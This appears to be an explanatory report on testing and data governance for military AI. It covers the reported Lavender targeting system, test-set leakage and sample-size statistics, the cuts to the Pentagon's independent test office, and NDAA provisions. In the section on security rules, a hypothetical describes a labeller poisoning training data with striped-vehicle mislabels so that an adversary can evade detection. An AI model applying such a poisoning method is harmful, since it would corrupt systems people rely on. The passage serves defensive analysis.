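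According to the officers, Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad from data such as their communications. It then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At first it was only an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and found it 90% accurate. The army then authorised its sweeping use, and officers no longer had to examine the intelligence behind each result. One said he had "zero added value as a human" and spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

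The reported check was statistically reasonable. If the sample was 300 people, 90% accuracy implies a true figure between about 86% and 93%. The officers said that Lavender marked up to 37,000 people at its peak. An error rate of 10% would mean that about 3,700 of them were wrongly marked, with a range of about 2,600 to 5,100 from sampling uncertainty alone. A larger sample would have narrowed that range, but people would still have had to judge whether a 10% error rate was acceptable in decisions about people's lives.

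The 90% figure also applied only to the settings in use when the staff drew the sample. An officer told +972 Magazine that on days without enough targets, the army attacked people with lower scores. He said the army also sometimes used a broader definition of a Hamas operative, and the system then flagged police officers and civil defence workers. Either change would have called for a new check, as a new dataset version would in the launcher programme.

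The training examples may have had the same problem. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely, and that the data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, whom he did not regard as militants. Such examples would have taught the system to look for people who communicated like civilians. Checking the results might not reveal the problem, because a reviewer with the same loose definition would count a civil defence worker as correct. The article describes the 90% in one place as accuracy about "affiliation with Hamas" and in another as the share who belonged to its military wing. These are different groups, and only a written labelling rule could show which one the staff had counted.

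The Israeli military denies the central claims. In an account last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) calls Lavender a database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives it may attack. Under its rules, a trained analyst must identify every target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and a person's presence in the database can't be the sole basis for either decision. In a statement to the Guardian, the IDF also denied using AI to identify members of terrorist groups or to predict who belongs to one.

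That last denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture. In a recording obtained by +972 Magazine, the head of the data science and AI centre at Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. The speaker also stressed that people make the final decisions. The lecture is good evidence that the military had such a tool, but it doesn't show how officers used one after October 2023.

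Both sides could be describing human review accurately, since written rules can require an independent examination while officers under pressure for more targets spend 20 seconds on each. Records of the sample, the definition of an operative and the time analysts spent would settle much of the argument. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that there was no indication of a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

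By the IDF's own account, both Lavender and a companion tool for finding buildings draw on intelligence that analysts have already gathered, assessed and categorised. If one of those analysts wrongly categorised a man as an operative, the next analyst might find the mistake repeated in the database and take it as a second, independent piece of evidence.

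## Choosing test data and keeping the testers independent

The analysts who review the launcher programme's labels can all make the same mistake, and a model trained on those labels will repeat it. A test can expose the mistake if its images come from a different source than the training data and the people who choose them don't answer to the model's builders. Both conditions are hard to meet, because the easiest test images to get are part of the training collection, and since May 2025 the department has cut the office that oversees independent testing.

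### Near-copies of the training images

Drawing a fifth of the 200,000 images at random is the simplest way to make a test set, but it can inflate the model's score. Suppose each drone pass yields ten launcher pictures, the most that the programme's contract allows, and all ten show the same vehicle beside the same barn in the same light. If one of them is in the test set, the chance that the other nine are all there too is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. Almost every test launcher therefore has a near-copy among the training images, and the model can score well by recognising the barn instead of the launcher.

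Engineers call this leakage, and they prevent it by splitting the images by place and time instead of one by one. The programme could reserve whole sites for testing and use test images taken at least a season after the last training image, so that the crops, snow and tyre tracks are different. It should also keep some of its mock-up launchers out of training, because a dummy with a dented door is recognisable at any site. If the model finds 97 of 100 launchers in a random split but 81 of 100 at sites not used in training, the lower figure is the better guide to wartime performance, because the enemy will choose where to put its launchers.

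Keeping test sites separate reduces the variety of the training data. If the winter forest images come from only four sites, reserving one for testing leaves three for training. The engineers can add the fourth site to the training data after the test, but then the testers need a new site for the next version.

Testers also have to spread the images over the conditions of use. A random sample reflects how the images were collected, so if drones mostly flew over deserts in summer, most of the test images will show desert in summer. It is safer to set a number of images for each of the twelve conditions first and then look for images to fill it. If the testers can't find any for winter forest, they know before running the model that the available images don't cover that condition.

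### Who controls the data in each round of testing

Three groups test a military AI system, and their work often overlaps.

| Testing | Main question | Who runs it | Who controls the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's tests | Has the model learned its task? | The company's engineers | The company, which can see every image and answer |
| Developmental testing | Does the system meet its specifications, and where does it break? | Government test teams that support the programme office | The company and the government share a test set, and the government may hold back another |
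| Operational testing | Can military users do their job with the system in realistic conditions? | A military service's operational test agency, with DOT&E oversight for programmes on its list | The testers, who keep their images from the company |

The main rules for operational testing are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which divides data into four sets. Developers train the model on the training set and tune its settings on the validation set. They share a test set with the testers so that everyone measures performance consistently. The testers keep an independent test set to themselves, which must have "no common instance" with the other three.

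A video frame taken a thirtieth of a second after a training frame is arguably a different instance, so a programme could satisfy that wording and still have leakage. A tester who wants to object can cite other parts of the manual, which require test plans to explain how the training and test data relate, including differences in their sources and the conditions they cover. The manual also suggests measuring how similar the two sets are.

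The programme manager must give the testers the training data, the accompanying records and the model's technical specifications so that they can make these checks. The manager and the testers also set up a "trusted agent" to help develop and maintain the test sets. The test strategy must describe how the independent set will be built and kept up to date. It must also include data cards, which the CDAO's Toolkit only recommends.

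The independent test set must represent real operations, draw on existing scenarios such as those the department uses for planning, and include examples unlike the training data. If those scenarios include a winter war in a forest, the launcher programme's testers have a strong argument for requiring winter images, even though the collection has almost none. DOT&E reviews requests to depart from the manual, but only for programmes on its oversight list.

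For developmental testing, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes setting aside 10 to 30% of the data, part of it for the developers' own tests and part for outside testers. It recommends that testers help make the split and advises checking that the parts are statistically similar. This is a reasonable way to find out whether the model has learned from its examples, but not whether the collected data left out conditions such as winter forest.

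A separate Department of Defense instruction requires officials to verify, validate and accredit the data behind AI models. The department's guidebook defines verification as checking whether the data are correct, sufficient and free of tampering, and validation as checking whether they suit the mission. Accreditation is an official's approval of the data for a particular use, much like the data sign-off in the launcher programme. The instruction leaves the details to the military services and agencies, and in February 2025 there was still no official guidance on how to comply. According to the guidebook, testers are expected to insist on being the approving authority for independent test data, but the guidebook doesn't give them that power.

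### How many launchers a test needs

If a system misses a share p of launchers, the chance that it finds n of them in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 10%, testers need a test that a system missing 10% would pass no more than 5% of the time. Since 0.9²⁸ is 5.2% and 0.9²⁹ is 4.7%, they need 29 launchers and no misses. Stricter claims take many more:

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Launchers needed in one condition, with no misses | Launchers needed for all twelve conditions |
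|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10% missed | 29 | 348 |
| Fewer than 5% missed | 59 | 708 |
| Fewer than 1% missed | 299 | 3,588 |

A test with 29 launchers drawn from all twelve conditions would support the claim only for the average across those conditions, because each condition would contribute only two or three launchers.

Allowing no misses also makes the test very hard to pass, even for a good system. A system that misses only 1% of launchers is far better than the 10% claim requires, but it has only about a 3% chance of finding all 348. The testers could instead use 100 launchers in each condition and allow up to four misses. Passing would still support the 10% claim, and the system with a 1% miss rate would have about a 96% chance of passing in all twelve conditions. This takes 1,200 launchers, the number the programme planned to hold back.

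The calculation assumes that each launcher image is an independent trial, but ten images from one drone pass are not independent. A standard correction divides the number of images by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of images per pass and ρ measures how alike the results within a pass are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With ten images per pass and a ρ of 0.5, 100 launcher images provide about as much information as 18 independent ones, which is too few even for the 10% claim. Testers should therefore plan the size of a test by the number of separate passes and sites.

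Testers must also count false alarms, since a model that marked every picture as a launcher would never miss one. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the example of a chemical detector that may raise too many false alarms for troops to use it, because its developers are rewarded mainly for detecting attacks. To show that fewer than 0.1% of pictures without launchers trigger an alarm, the launcher programme would need to test the model on 2,995 such pictures and get no alarms. These pictures are easy to find, because 97% of the programme's collection shows no launcher.

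A secret test also becomes less reliable when developers can take it repeatedly. Suppose a company submits 20 versions of a model that each miss 10% of launchers. Each version has about a 2% chance of passing the four-miss test in one condition by luck. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is about 38%. The versions would probably share many errors, which would lower the figure, but the testers should still limit the number of attempts and use new images for the final one.

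Statistics can't determine whether a 10% miss rate is acceptable. A National Academies committee that studied AI testing for the Air Force concluded that the amount of testing needed depends as much on the users as on the developers and testers. The operational testing manual requires testers to define what makes a test adequate but sets no minimum number of examples. The launcher programme's commanders should set the acceptable miss rate before they see the results, so that knowing whether the system would pass can't influence their choice.

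### When there are too few real launchers

Testing the 1% claim would use 3,588 of the programme's 6,000 launcher images, leaving 2,412 for training. Even that number assumes each image counts as a separate trial. Real pictures of an adversary's launchers are hard to get, so programme staff will be tempted to generate some with software.

Synthetic data can be altered photographs, blends of several photographs or images from a simulation. Testers can use it for controlled experiments, such as adding snow to a real picture of a launcher in ten steps to see when the model stops recognising the launcher. They can also create thousands of combinations of angle, light and camouflage to search for weaknesses. If the model fails on a realistic synthetic image, testers have a good reason to stage the same scene with a mock-up.

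A pass on simulated images is much weaker evidence. If the software draws launchers with slightly sharper edges than a real camera would record, a model trained on its images may learn to rely on sharp edges. It would then do well on test images from the same software and badly on real images of a forest. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, neither developers nor users typically know in advance which details a model will rely on, so they can't be sure that the simulation reproduces those details correctly.

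The guidebook suggests comparing real and synthetic data with principal components analysis, a method that finds the main ways a set of images varies. Very different results for the two sets point to a flaw in the synthetic images. Similar results are less informative, because the detail the model uses may contribute little to the overall variation.

Suppose the launcher system finds all 299 synthetic launchers in a winter forest test but misses 3 of 29 real ones. The real images alone are consistent with a miss rate of up to about 25%, and more synthetic images can't lower that figure unless the testers show that the model treats the two kinds alike. Reporting a combined result of 3 misses in 328 would be misleading.

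The operational testing manual allows an independent test set to contain real data, synthetic data or both, and requires test plans to identify which is which. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) supports simulation because live tests can't cover every combat situation, but calls for rigorously comparing simulations with physical tests. GovCIO Media & Research's *Defense Officials Highlight ‘Problem-First’ Approach to AI Development* (2026) covers a conference where Maj. Christopher Clark, an AI lead in the Marine Corps, said that synthetic data for prototypes are clean and organised, and that the systems often work poorly on messy real data.

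The launcher programme's best compromise is probably to use synthetic images to find weaknesses and photographs of mock-ups to measure performance. Mock-ups aren't perfect copies of enemy launchers, but the photographs are taken with a real camera in real snow.

### The Air Force experiment of 2021

In December 2021 Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental targeting program that did badly when its data came from a different sensor. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant, then from one that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the new data, although its own estimate was 90%. He blamed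 the choice of training data.

The change that Defense One called a "subtle tweak" altered the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all at once, so it is unclear which of them caused the failure. The article also doesn't give the number of images or the criteria for a correct answer. If the program was right on 5 of 20 images, for example, its true accuracy could have been between about 11% and 47%, which is still far below 90%.

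The false confidence may have been worse than the low accuracy. An analyst can work with a program that often fails if it gives low scores to the images it is likely to get wrong, because the analyst then knows which images to check. Testers can measure whether the scores are reliable by collecting the images scored near 0.9 and counting how many contain a launcher. If only 25 of 100 do, the analyst can't use the scores to decide what to check.

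The rules have changed since then. The 2024 manual's requirement for unfamiliar examples should lead testers to try a new sensor angle before a system is in use, and the Department of Defense (2025) has added a guidebook on developmental testing of autonomous systems. Image models have also improved greatly, so 25% is a poor estimate of a current model's performance. But the 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems still lists sensitivity to small changes in input among the reasons nobody can test such systems comprehensively.

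### Models that may already have seen the test

A general-purpose model is harder to test because its undisclosed training data may include the test material, such as archived satellite pictures or public exam questions. The two main documents on test data do not yet cover generative AI, which includes chatbots. The Department of Defense manual excludes it until test procedures mature, and the 2025 guidebook leaves it to later editions.

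To check whether a model has memorised answers to public questions, testers can change the questions in ways that shouldn't make them harder. If a chatbot correctly gives the range of a well-known rocket launcher, they can describe an invented launcher and ask the same question. A large fall in the score suggests memorisation, unless the new questions are harder. A more reliable method is to write new questions or stage new photographs after the vendor has finished training.

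A new test stays new only if the vendor doesn't get a copy. Testers can ensure this by running the model on government computers. Otherwise, they must rely on a contract that forbids the vendor from keeping the questions.

If an expert needs an hour to write and check each question, ten experts would need about seven and a half weeks to replace a test with 299 questions for each of ten skills. The January 2026 strategy calls for new models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. The department can keep that schedule only if it already has secret questions ready.

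Many tasks also have no single right answer. A picture either shows a launcher or it doesn't, but two experts may disagree about whether a battle plan would work. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* quotes an officer who expected that, "for the foreseeable future", people would have to check whether AI-generated plans were viable. Tests of such plans need expert graders, who should not know which model or person wrote each plan.

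When the government can't query the model separately from the system around it, the guidebook advises testing the whole system for known weaknesses of machine learning, such as very poor worst-case results. It also recommends red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail.

### The cuts to the independent test office

Congress created DOT&E in 1983 after failures such as the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which did badly in tests. Its director reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress, so a programme's managers can't suppress bad results. William LaPlante, a former Pentagon acquisition chief, doubted that the Air Force's own test centre would "have the clout" to get problems fixed without DOT&E, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*.

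On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered a reorganisation that cut the office from 126 authorized civilian posts to 30 and ended its contractor support. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that 106 of the 126 posts were filled at the time. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, shows a partial recovery to 45 posts by January 2026. The recovery was uneven, with the land warfare team going from 19 posts before the order to 5 in January and the cyber team from 10 to 9.

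Hegseth's memorandum gave efficiency and speed as the main reasons for the cuts. An internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and he expected to save $300 million a year. In a November 2025 speech on buying weapons faster, he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk" (quoted in Defense News, *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, 2026). The argument for speed is serious, since troops who wait two more years for a useful weapon are also at risk. But Democratic members of Congress objected in a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) that by May 2026 the department had provided no analysis to justify the cuts.

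The number of programmes under DOT&E's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The cuts don't explain all of this, because some programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, and DOT&E decided that others no longer needed its oversight. Even with the shorter list, the number of programmes per authorized civilian post rose from about two before the order to nearly six when the office had 30 posts, and was just under four when it had 45.

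Staff who oversee individual programmes told GAO that they had been assigned more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They warned that weapons with undocumented shortcomings could reach troops. These officials have an interest in defending their office, and Defense News pointed out that GAO had not confirmed a case of this. The lack of a confirmed case is only slightly reassuring, because undocumented shortcomings are hard for auditors to find.

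The cuts also disrupted DOT&E's access to test data for about two months. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organisation, manages the department's central store of raw test data under contract, and work on that contract stopped. If this had happened during the launcher programme's tests, officials might have been unable to check whether a new version missed the same launchers as the old one. GAO asked whether the department needs its own repository. It also found that the loss of secure workspace made classified programmes harder to oversee.

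Some programmes may avoid this oversight altogether. In February 2026, DOT&E's oversight list included only 15 of the roughly 110 efforts in the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast procedure for prototypes and early fielding. DOT&E staff were concerned that the military services could choose this procedure to avoid certain tests.

DOT&E now plans to rewrite its test manuals, make more use of contractors' data and greatly reduce the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing. Involving testers earlier is a good idea, and GAO recommended it in December 2025. Sharing results also makes sense for much hardware. For example, government testers can use a contractor's 500-hour engine test as evidence of the engine's durability. But a model's score on images its developer has already seen is weaker evidence of how it will perform on new ones, so the testers should still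 withhold some images from the developer.

The public has also lost easy access to the results. By the end of July 2026 DOT&E had removed its unclassified annual reports from its website. Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, citing Bloomberg, says that Director Amy Henninger ordered the removal and that the office moved the reports to a restricted network. The department said the removal was meant to strengthen operational security. On 17 August the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, found that the files were still on the department's website but no longer linked, and it published its own copies. By law, the director must still give Congress an unclassified version of each annual report.

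## How Congress can reach the data

Congress can order the Department of Defense to handle data in a certain way, hold back money until the department complies, or ask officials what data they have. Most AI provisions in recent defence laws lead to a policy, a briefing or a report, so the data change only if someone in the department then acts.

The table lists the instruments from strongest to weakest, with an invented use of each on the launcher programme.

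| Instrument | Example | Can it change the dataset? |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement in a law | Two analysts must separately label a tenth of the images | Yes |
| Limit on funds | The programme can't spend $10 million until independent experts have checked the labels | Yes, if the condition concerns the data |
| Reporting duty | The department must report label errors every year | No, it produces a document |
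| Committee report language | A committee directs the Army to give a briefing on winter images | No, it produces a document |
| Commissioned audit | GAO examines how the programme checks its labels | Only if officials follow the recommendations or Congress makes them law |
| Hearing or letter | A senator asks why winter images are missing | Only if officials decide to act |

A law binds officials who disagree with it, but it is slow to change. A required number of images is even harder to revise in a statute than in a contract, so Congress would do better to require a method, such as double labelling, and let the programme set the numbers.

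Limits on funds can delay the work they are meant to improve. Section 1509 of the fiscal 2026 authorization act restricts money for a project to connect the services' sensors and weapons until the Secretary of Defense provides a framework for guiding investment and measuring progress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). A similar limit would give the launcher programme's manager a strong reason to finish the label check. But if the programme needed the $10 million for winter images and the check lasted until March, the programme would miss the season.

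A report to Congress has more force if officials must send it before they act, because members can still object in time. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee draft from May 2026, would make the Secretary notify Congress and wait 15 days before moving certain cybersecurity functions.

Committees also give instructions in the reports that accompany their bills. These instructions aren't law, but officials usually follow them because the same members will write next year's bill. The May draft directs the Air Force, working with the Army, to brief the House committee by 1 December 2026 on lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The deadline fell a week before Congress released the final versions of the bill. The instruction covers research plans, suppliers and the role of an Air Force laboratory, but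 not the data used to train lidar models.

Congress can turn an audit's recommendations into law. The House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), released on 8 December, has a section on carrying out GAO's recommendations about technical data for the F-35 fighter. In its June summary of its own bill, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed new GAO studies of whistleblower protections and the department's nondisclosure agreements. Both subjects matter to an analyst under pressure to approve a bad dataset.

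Letters from a member of Congress work best when the member keeps asking. In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for a staff briefing within 60 days on a new steering committee for advanced AI. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that even one or a few interested members could keep such a committee from becoming a formality.

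The British House of Commons Defence Committee has less power over military data than Congress does. In its January 2025 report, *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence*, the committee found the country's defence AI sector under-developed and urged the Ministry of Defence to improve its digital infrastructure, data management and skills. By convention the government replies to such reports within two months, but it can reject the recommendations. The committee can't write a data rule into law or withhold the ministry's money. Congress can do both, although in fiscal 2026 it mostly asked for policies and reports.

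### Duties and deadlines in the fiscal 2026 act

The fiscal 2026 authorization act became law on 18 December 2025 with nearly two dozen AI provisions. The table covers those most relevant to data and testing. "Defence committees" means the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers.

| Section | Duty | Deadline | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1512 | Write an AI security policy and review current practice | Policy by 16 June 2026, report by 31 August 2026 | Armed services committees receive the report |
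| 1513 | Write a security framework and apply it to contractors | Progress update by 16 June 2026, no date for the framework | Defence committees |
| 1533 | Set up a team to assess AI models | Team by 1 June 2026, framework by 1 June 2027, major systems assessed by 1 January 2028 | Defence committees, within 30 days of each step's completion |
| 1534 | Set up a task force on test environments | Task force by 1 April 2026, briefing by 1 August 2026 | Defence committees |
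| 1061 | Report waivers of the autonomous weapons directive | Within 30 days of each waiver | Defence committees |
| 245 | Set rules for biological data | 18 December 2026 | Nobody in Congress |
| 6602 | Supply model contract terms and track AI performance | None for either duty | Intelligence agencies receive the terms |
| 6603 | Set standards for testing AI models | None | Nobody in Congress |

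Several of these deadlines have passed, but outsiders can't easily tell whether officials met them. None of the sections requires the department to publish the result or sets a penalty for lateness. For example, section 1535 set a deadline of 1 April 2026 for creating the steering committee that Banks asked about, but Basumallik and colleagues found no public material showing whether it existed as of 30 June. The committee's report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027, by which time it may have met only three or four times.

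### Security rules for training data

Data poisoning means altering training data so that a model learns the wrong thing. The Congressional Research Service's summary lists it under section 1512, but the term appears in section 1513. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), an entry in ETO AGORA, a public archive of AI laws, contains the text of section 1512. That section covers related threats such as model tampering, data leakage and supply chain attacks, and calls for standards on testing, auditing and monitoring AI systems.

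Section 1513 applies more directly to the dataset because the technology it covers includes "data used in the development of such system", according to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). The department must amend its contract rules, or take similar action, to make contractors follow the new security practices. A company that labels images for the launcher programme would probably have to comply.

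Such rules could catch tampering that happens after the analysts finish. The programme could compute a digital fingerprint of every image and label file, then check before training that no file has changed. This check wouldn't detect a label that was wrong from the start.

Suppose a disloyal labeller marks ten launchers in winter forest as trucks, and all ten have a white stripe on the cab. The programme's contract allows up to ten wrong labels among the 500 launchers in winter forest, so the delivery passes if there are no other errors. The model may learn that a striped vehicle is a truck, and the adversary can then paint stripes on its real launchers. A reviewer who only counts errors would miss the attack, so the framework should also require someone to look for patterns in the errors.

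### Which systems the department must assess

Of the act's provisions, Section 1533 comes closest to a general check on AI models. It puts the CDAO in charge of a team that must write a standard assessment framework, which must include performance standards, testing procedures and requirements for documenting a model's development (ETO AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533*, 2025). The team could use the documentation requirement to make data cards compulsory, but the section doesn't mention training data, labels or test sets.

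The department has to assess only "major" systems under this section. Among other conditions, a major system must have at least 500 users in the department each year. If 480 analysts use the launcher system, it is exempt even if commanders order strikes based on what it finds. A chatbot that 600 people use for personnel work might qualify as major. Systems used only for research or testing are exempt until the department deploys them.

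Basumallik and colleagues warn that the exclusions could cover some of the most powerful and consequential systems, because few people may have access to them. A limit based on the number of users is easy to apply, but one based on the consequences of errors would suit military AI better. The section does tell the team to match the level of assessment to the risk of each use, so the team could write stricter rules for systems with few users.

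The briefings also have a weakness, because the Secretary's 30-day deadline to brief the defence committees starts only when each step is complete. If the team never finishes the framework, that clause never requires a briefing on it. With a fixed briefing date, Congress would have learned of the delay.

Section 1534 deals with "sandboxes", isolated computing environments where staff can try AI without affecting operational systems. ETO's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4* says the task force is to identify common requirements, consolidate existing sandboxes and streamline approvals to operate them. The launcher programme's testers could use a government-run sandbox to try a vendor's model on secret images without giving the vendor a copy of the images. The section provides a place to run such a test, but it does not provide the images.

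### Waivers for autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 allows the department to skip its usual review of an autonomous weapon for an urgent military need if the Deputy Secretary approves a waiver. The text in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* then requires the department to send the defence committees a written notice with the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The notice must be unclassified, although it can have a classified annex, and it doesn't have to mention data.

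If the department approved a six-month waiver on 1 March, it would have to notify the committees by 31 March, when the weapon might already be in use. Basumallik and colleagues recommend requiring another notice if a waiver outlasts its expected duration. Without one, a six-month exception could continue for years with little attention from Congress.

The section builds on two earlier duties. The fiscal 2024 act requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive, and the fiscal 2025 act requires yearly reports on lethal autonomous weapons through 2029. The presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the department until 3 September to update the directive, so an update on that date would have required a briefing by 3 October. These duties help Congress follow approvals, but a member would still have to ask whether the weapon was trained on images of snow.

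### A data rule for biology

The act's most direct rule about data concerns biological research. According to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 245*, the department must ensure that researchers collect and store certain biological data in ways that make them useful for AI. Its rules must include guidance on data quality measures such as completeness, security levels, and privacy protections. The department decides which datasets are important enough to qualify.

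The section applies only to data from research "entirely funded" by the department. If a university adds $50,000 to a $5 million military project, the results appear to fall outside the rule. The department must also consult researchers so that the rules are not overly burdensome. Even so, the section requires officials to change how people handle data, not just report to Congress.

Congress could write a similar section for military imagery. The section might require every programme that labels images at public expense to record each image's season, terrain and sensor, and to keep the labels in a format other programmes can use. These records would show which programmes had winter images, though they would not create any new ones.

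Section 1504, though not one of the act's AI sections, may also improve labels. It sets up a working group on data "ontologies", shared definitions of the things that data describe, to help the department's organisations exchange information. If the group agreed on what counts as a launcher, two services would be less likely to label the same covered vehicle differently. The services would still have to apply the definition to their old images.

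### Imagery models in the intelligence agencies

The NGA is both a defence agency and an intelligence agency, so the intelligence provisions could affect models trained on its imagery. Section 6602, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025), requires the intelligence agencies' chief information officer to supply template contract terms that address rights to AI datasets. Agency heads must consider these terms but don't have to use them.

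The section also directs agencies to promote the sharing of code, models and model weights (the numbers set during training). It doesn't require them to keep or share provenance records. If one agency gave another its launcher model, the second agency might not learn whether the training data included winter images.

Section 6603 requires standards for testing AI models in proportion to risk. ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603* shows that the standards must cover common uses such as object detection, which the launcher system performs. They must also describe secure environments where agencies can test models before they buy them. The standards apply only to intelligence agencies, and the officials who write them can decide how much to require of test data. Tech Policy Press' *The good bad and really weird AI provisions* fairly describes the two sections as a high-level overview of how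 agencies should manage AI's risks.

An intelligence bill in the House dealt more directly with training data. Bill Sponsor, a site that tracks legislation, lists a section on "harmonizing policies on the use of classified data in training or refining" AI models. The enacted text published by the Senate Intelligence Committee (2025) has four sections in its AI subtitle, and none has that title. A common policy could have helped the launcher programme, which may need classified images from several agencies with different rules.

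### What the fiscal 2027 bills would add

Congress wrote the FY2027 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) during a year of public disagreements between lawmakers and the Pentagon, which Field (2026) describes in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*. The Senate committee reported its bill on 16 June 2026, and the House passed its own on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released what it called negotiated language, and the House released a text the same day. Neither text was law yet, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two chambers had not settled everything.

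Five sections of the House's December bill bear on data or testing:

| Section | Subject | Relevance to the launcher programme |
|---|---|---|
| 212 | Deputy directors of DOT&E and availability of its annual reports | Could make test results easier to obtain |
| 217 | A test repository and regional test hubs | Could help find somewhere to photograph mock-ups in snow |
| 218 | Changes to an alternative testing route for designated programmes | Could affect how testers examine the system |
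| 234 | A pilot of automated tools for managing data security in AI systems | Could help protect images and labels |
| 237 | A demonstration of a "warfighting data ecosystem" | Could make it easier to share images |

Section 212 comes after DOT&E took its unclassified reports off its website. Easier access would help outside experts spot a missing test condition, but only if the reports described the test data.

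In the House's May draft, a section with the same title as section 217 would create a digital list of test facilities, their equipment and the people to contact, although the repository in section 217 sounds like a collection of test data. The launcher programme could search the list for a range in a snowy forest. The draft would also let officials open regional test hubs, but they would have to consider whether each region could provide realistic threats and environmental conditions. A hub in the right climate could help testers take the photographs that the programme lacks.

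#### The House's draft of the cyber title

The May draft's cyber title had four proposals that could affect data. The one that would most directly benefit datasets would let the department use operations, procurement or research funds at any stage of a software system's life. This would give all software programmes much the same freedom that the Budget Activity 8 pilot gives selected ones.

Another proposal would create a department-wide programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. An incident could include a serious loss of performance in realistic conditions, such as when a launcher-detection model finds only 40 of 100 launchers in winter forest. An official would decide whether each case needed a local, programme-level or department-wide response. In a department-wide case, the programme using the AI system would have to write a plan to correct the problem and prove it had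 carried out the plan before it could continue to use the system.

The proposal would also protect employees of contractors and subcontractors who report problems in good faith. Someone at a labelling company who noticed 400 mislabelled launchers could therefore report them without going through the company that made the mistake. But if the official classed the problem as programme-level, the proposal would not require a written plan, and the programme could leave the labels as they were.

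A third proposal would require the department to update its policy on AI and the use of force. The policy would cover systems that support "target development", so it would probably apply to the launcher system even if that system only marked images for analysts. The policy would also need rules on auditability and on fielding systems quickly after major changes to their data. This would close much of the gap left by Directive 3000.09, which exempts unarmed tools.

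The fourth proposal would write into law a goal of deploying new AI systems on the department's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release, similar to the goal in Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy. The systems would still have to meet all testing requirements, but the draft doesn't fund the secret test questions that testers would need to have ready.

#### The Senate committee's version

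The Senate committee wanted to write the review process for autonomous weapons and AI into law, including standards for human judgment, testing requirements, prohibited uses and a central store of incident reports. Basumallik and colleagues describe the Senate's text as much more detailed than the House's. The department could not drop such rules by revising a directive, but Congress would have to amend them when the technology changed. Basumallik and colleagues suggest having the rules expire after one or two years so that Congress has to review them.

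The committee also proposed making contractors justify restrictions on technical data. If a court or contracting officer treated labels as technical data, the proposal could help the launcher programme give the labels to a new company for retraining. It might help more than any other Senate proposal when a programme already has good labels but can't share them.

These were opening positions in a negotiation, and the final act may differ from both.

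### Target data and training data

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), as reported in May, has a section on reviewing how intelligence agencies use AI to support targeting. Such a review would have to distinguish training data from target data, which are records about specific places or people that forces might attack.

A committee that asks only for "the data behind the strike" may get the wrong records, because the error could be in a target list or in a model's output. Suppose aircraft strike a school that a target list still describes as a barracks, two years after the soldiers left and the school moved in. Investigators should ask who last checked the record and why nobody corrected it. Retraining a model won't correct the list. But if a model mistook a recent picture of the school for a barracks, they should ask for the training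 images, the labels and the test results.

### The October bill on commercial models

In October 2026, Banks and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a separate bill on large AI contractors, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it would apply to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more with the department, subject to some other conditions. The Secretary would have 180 days to issue the reporting rules.

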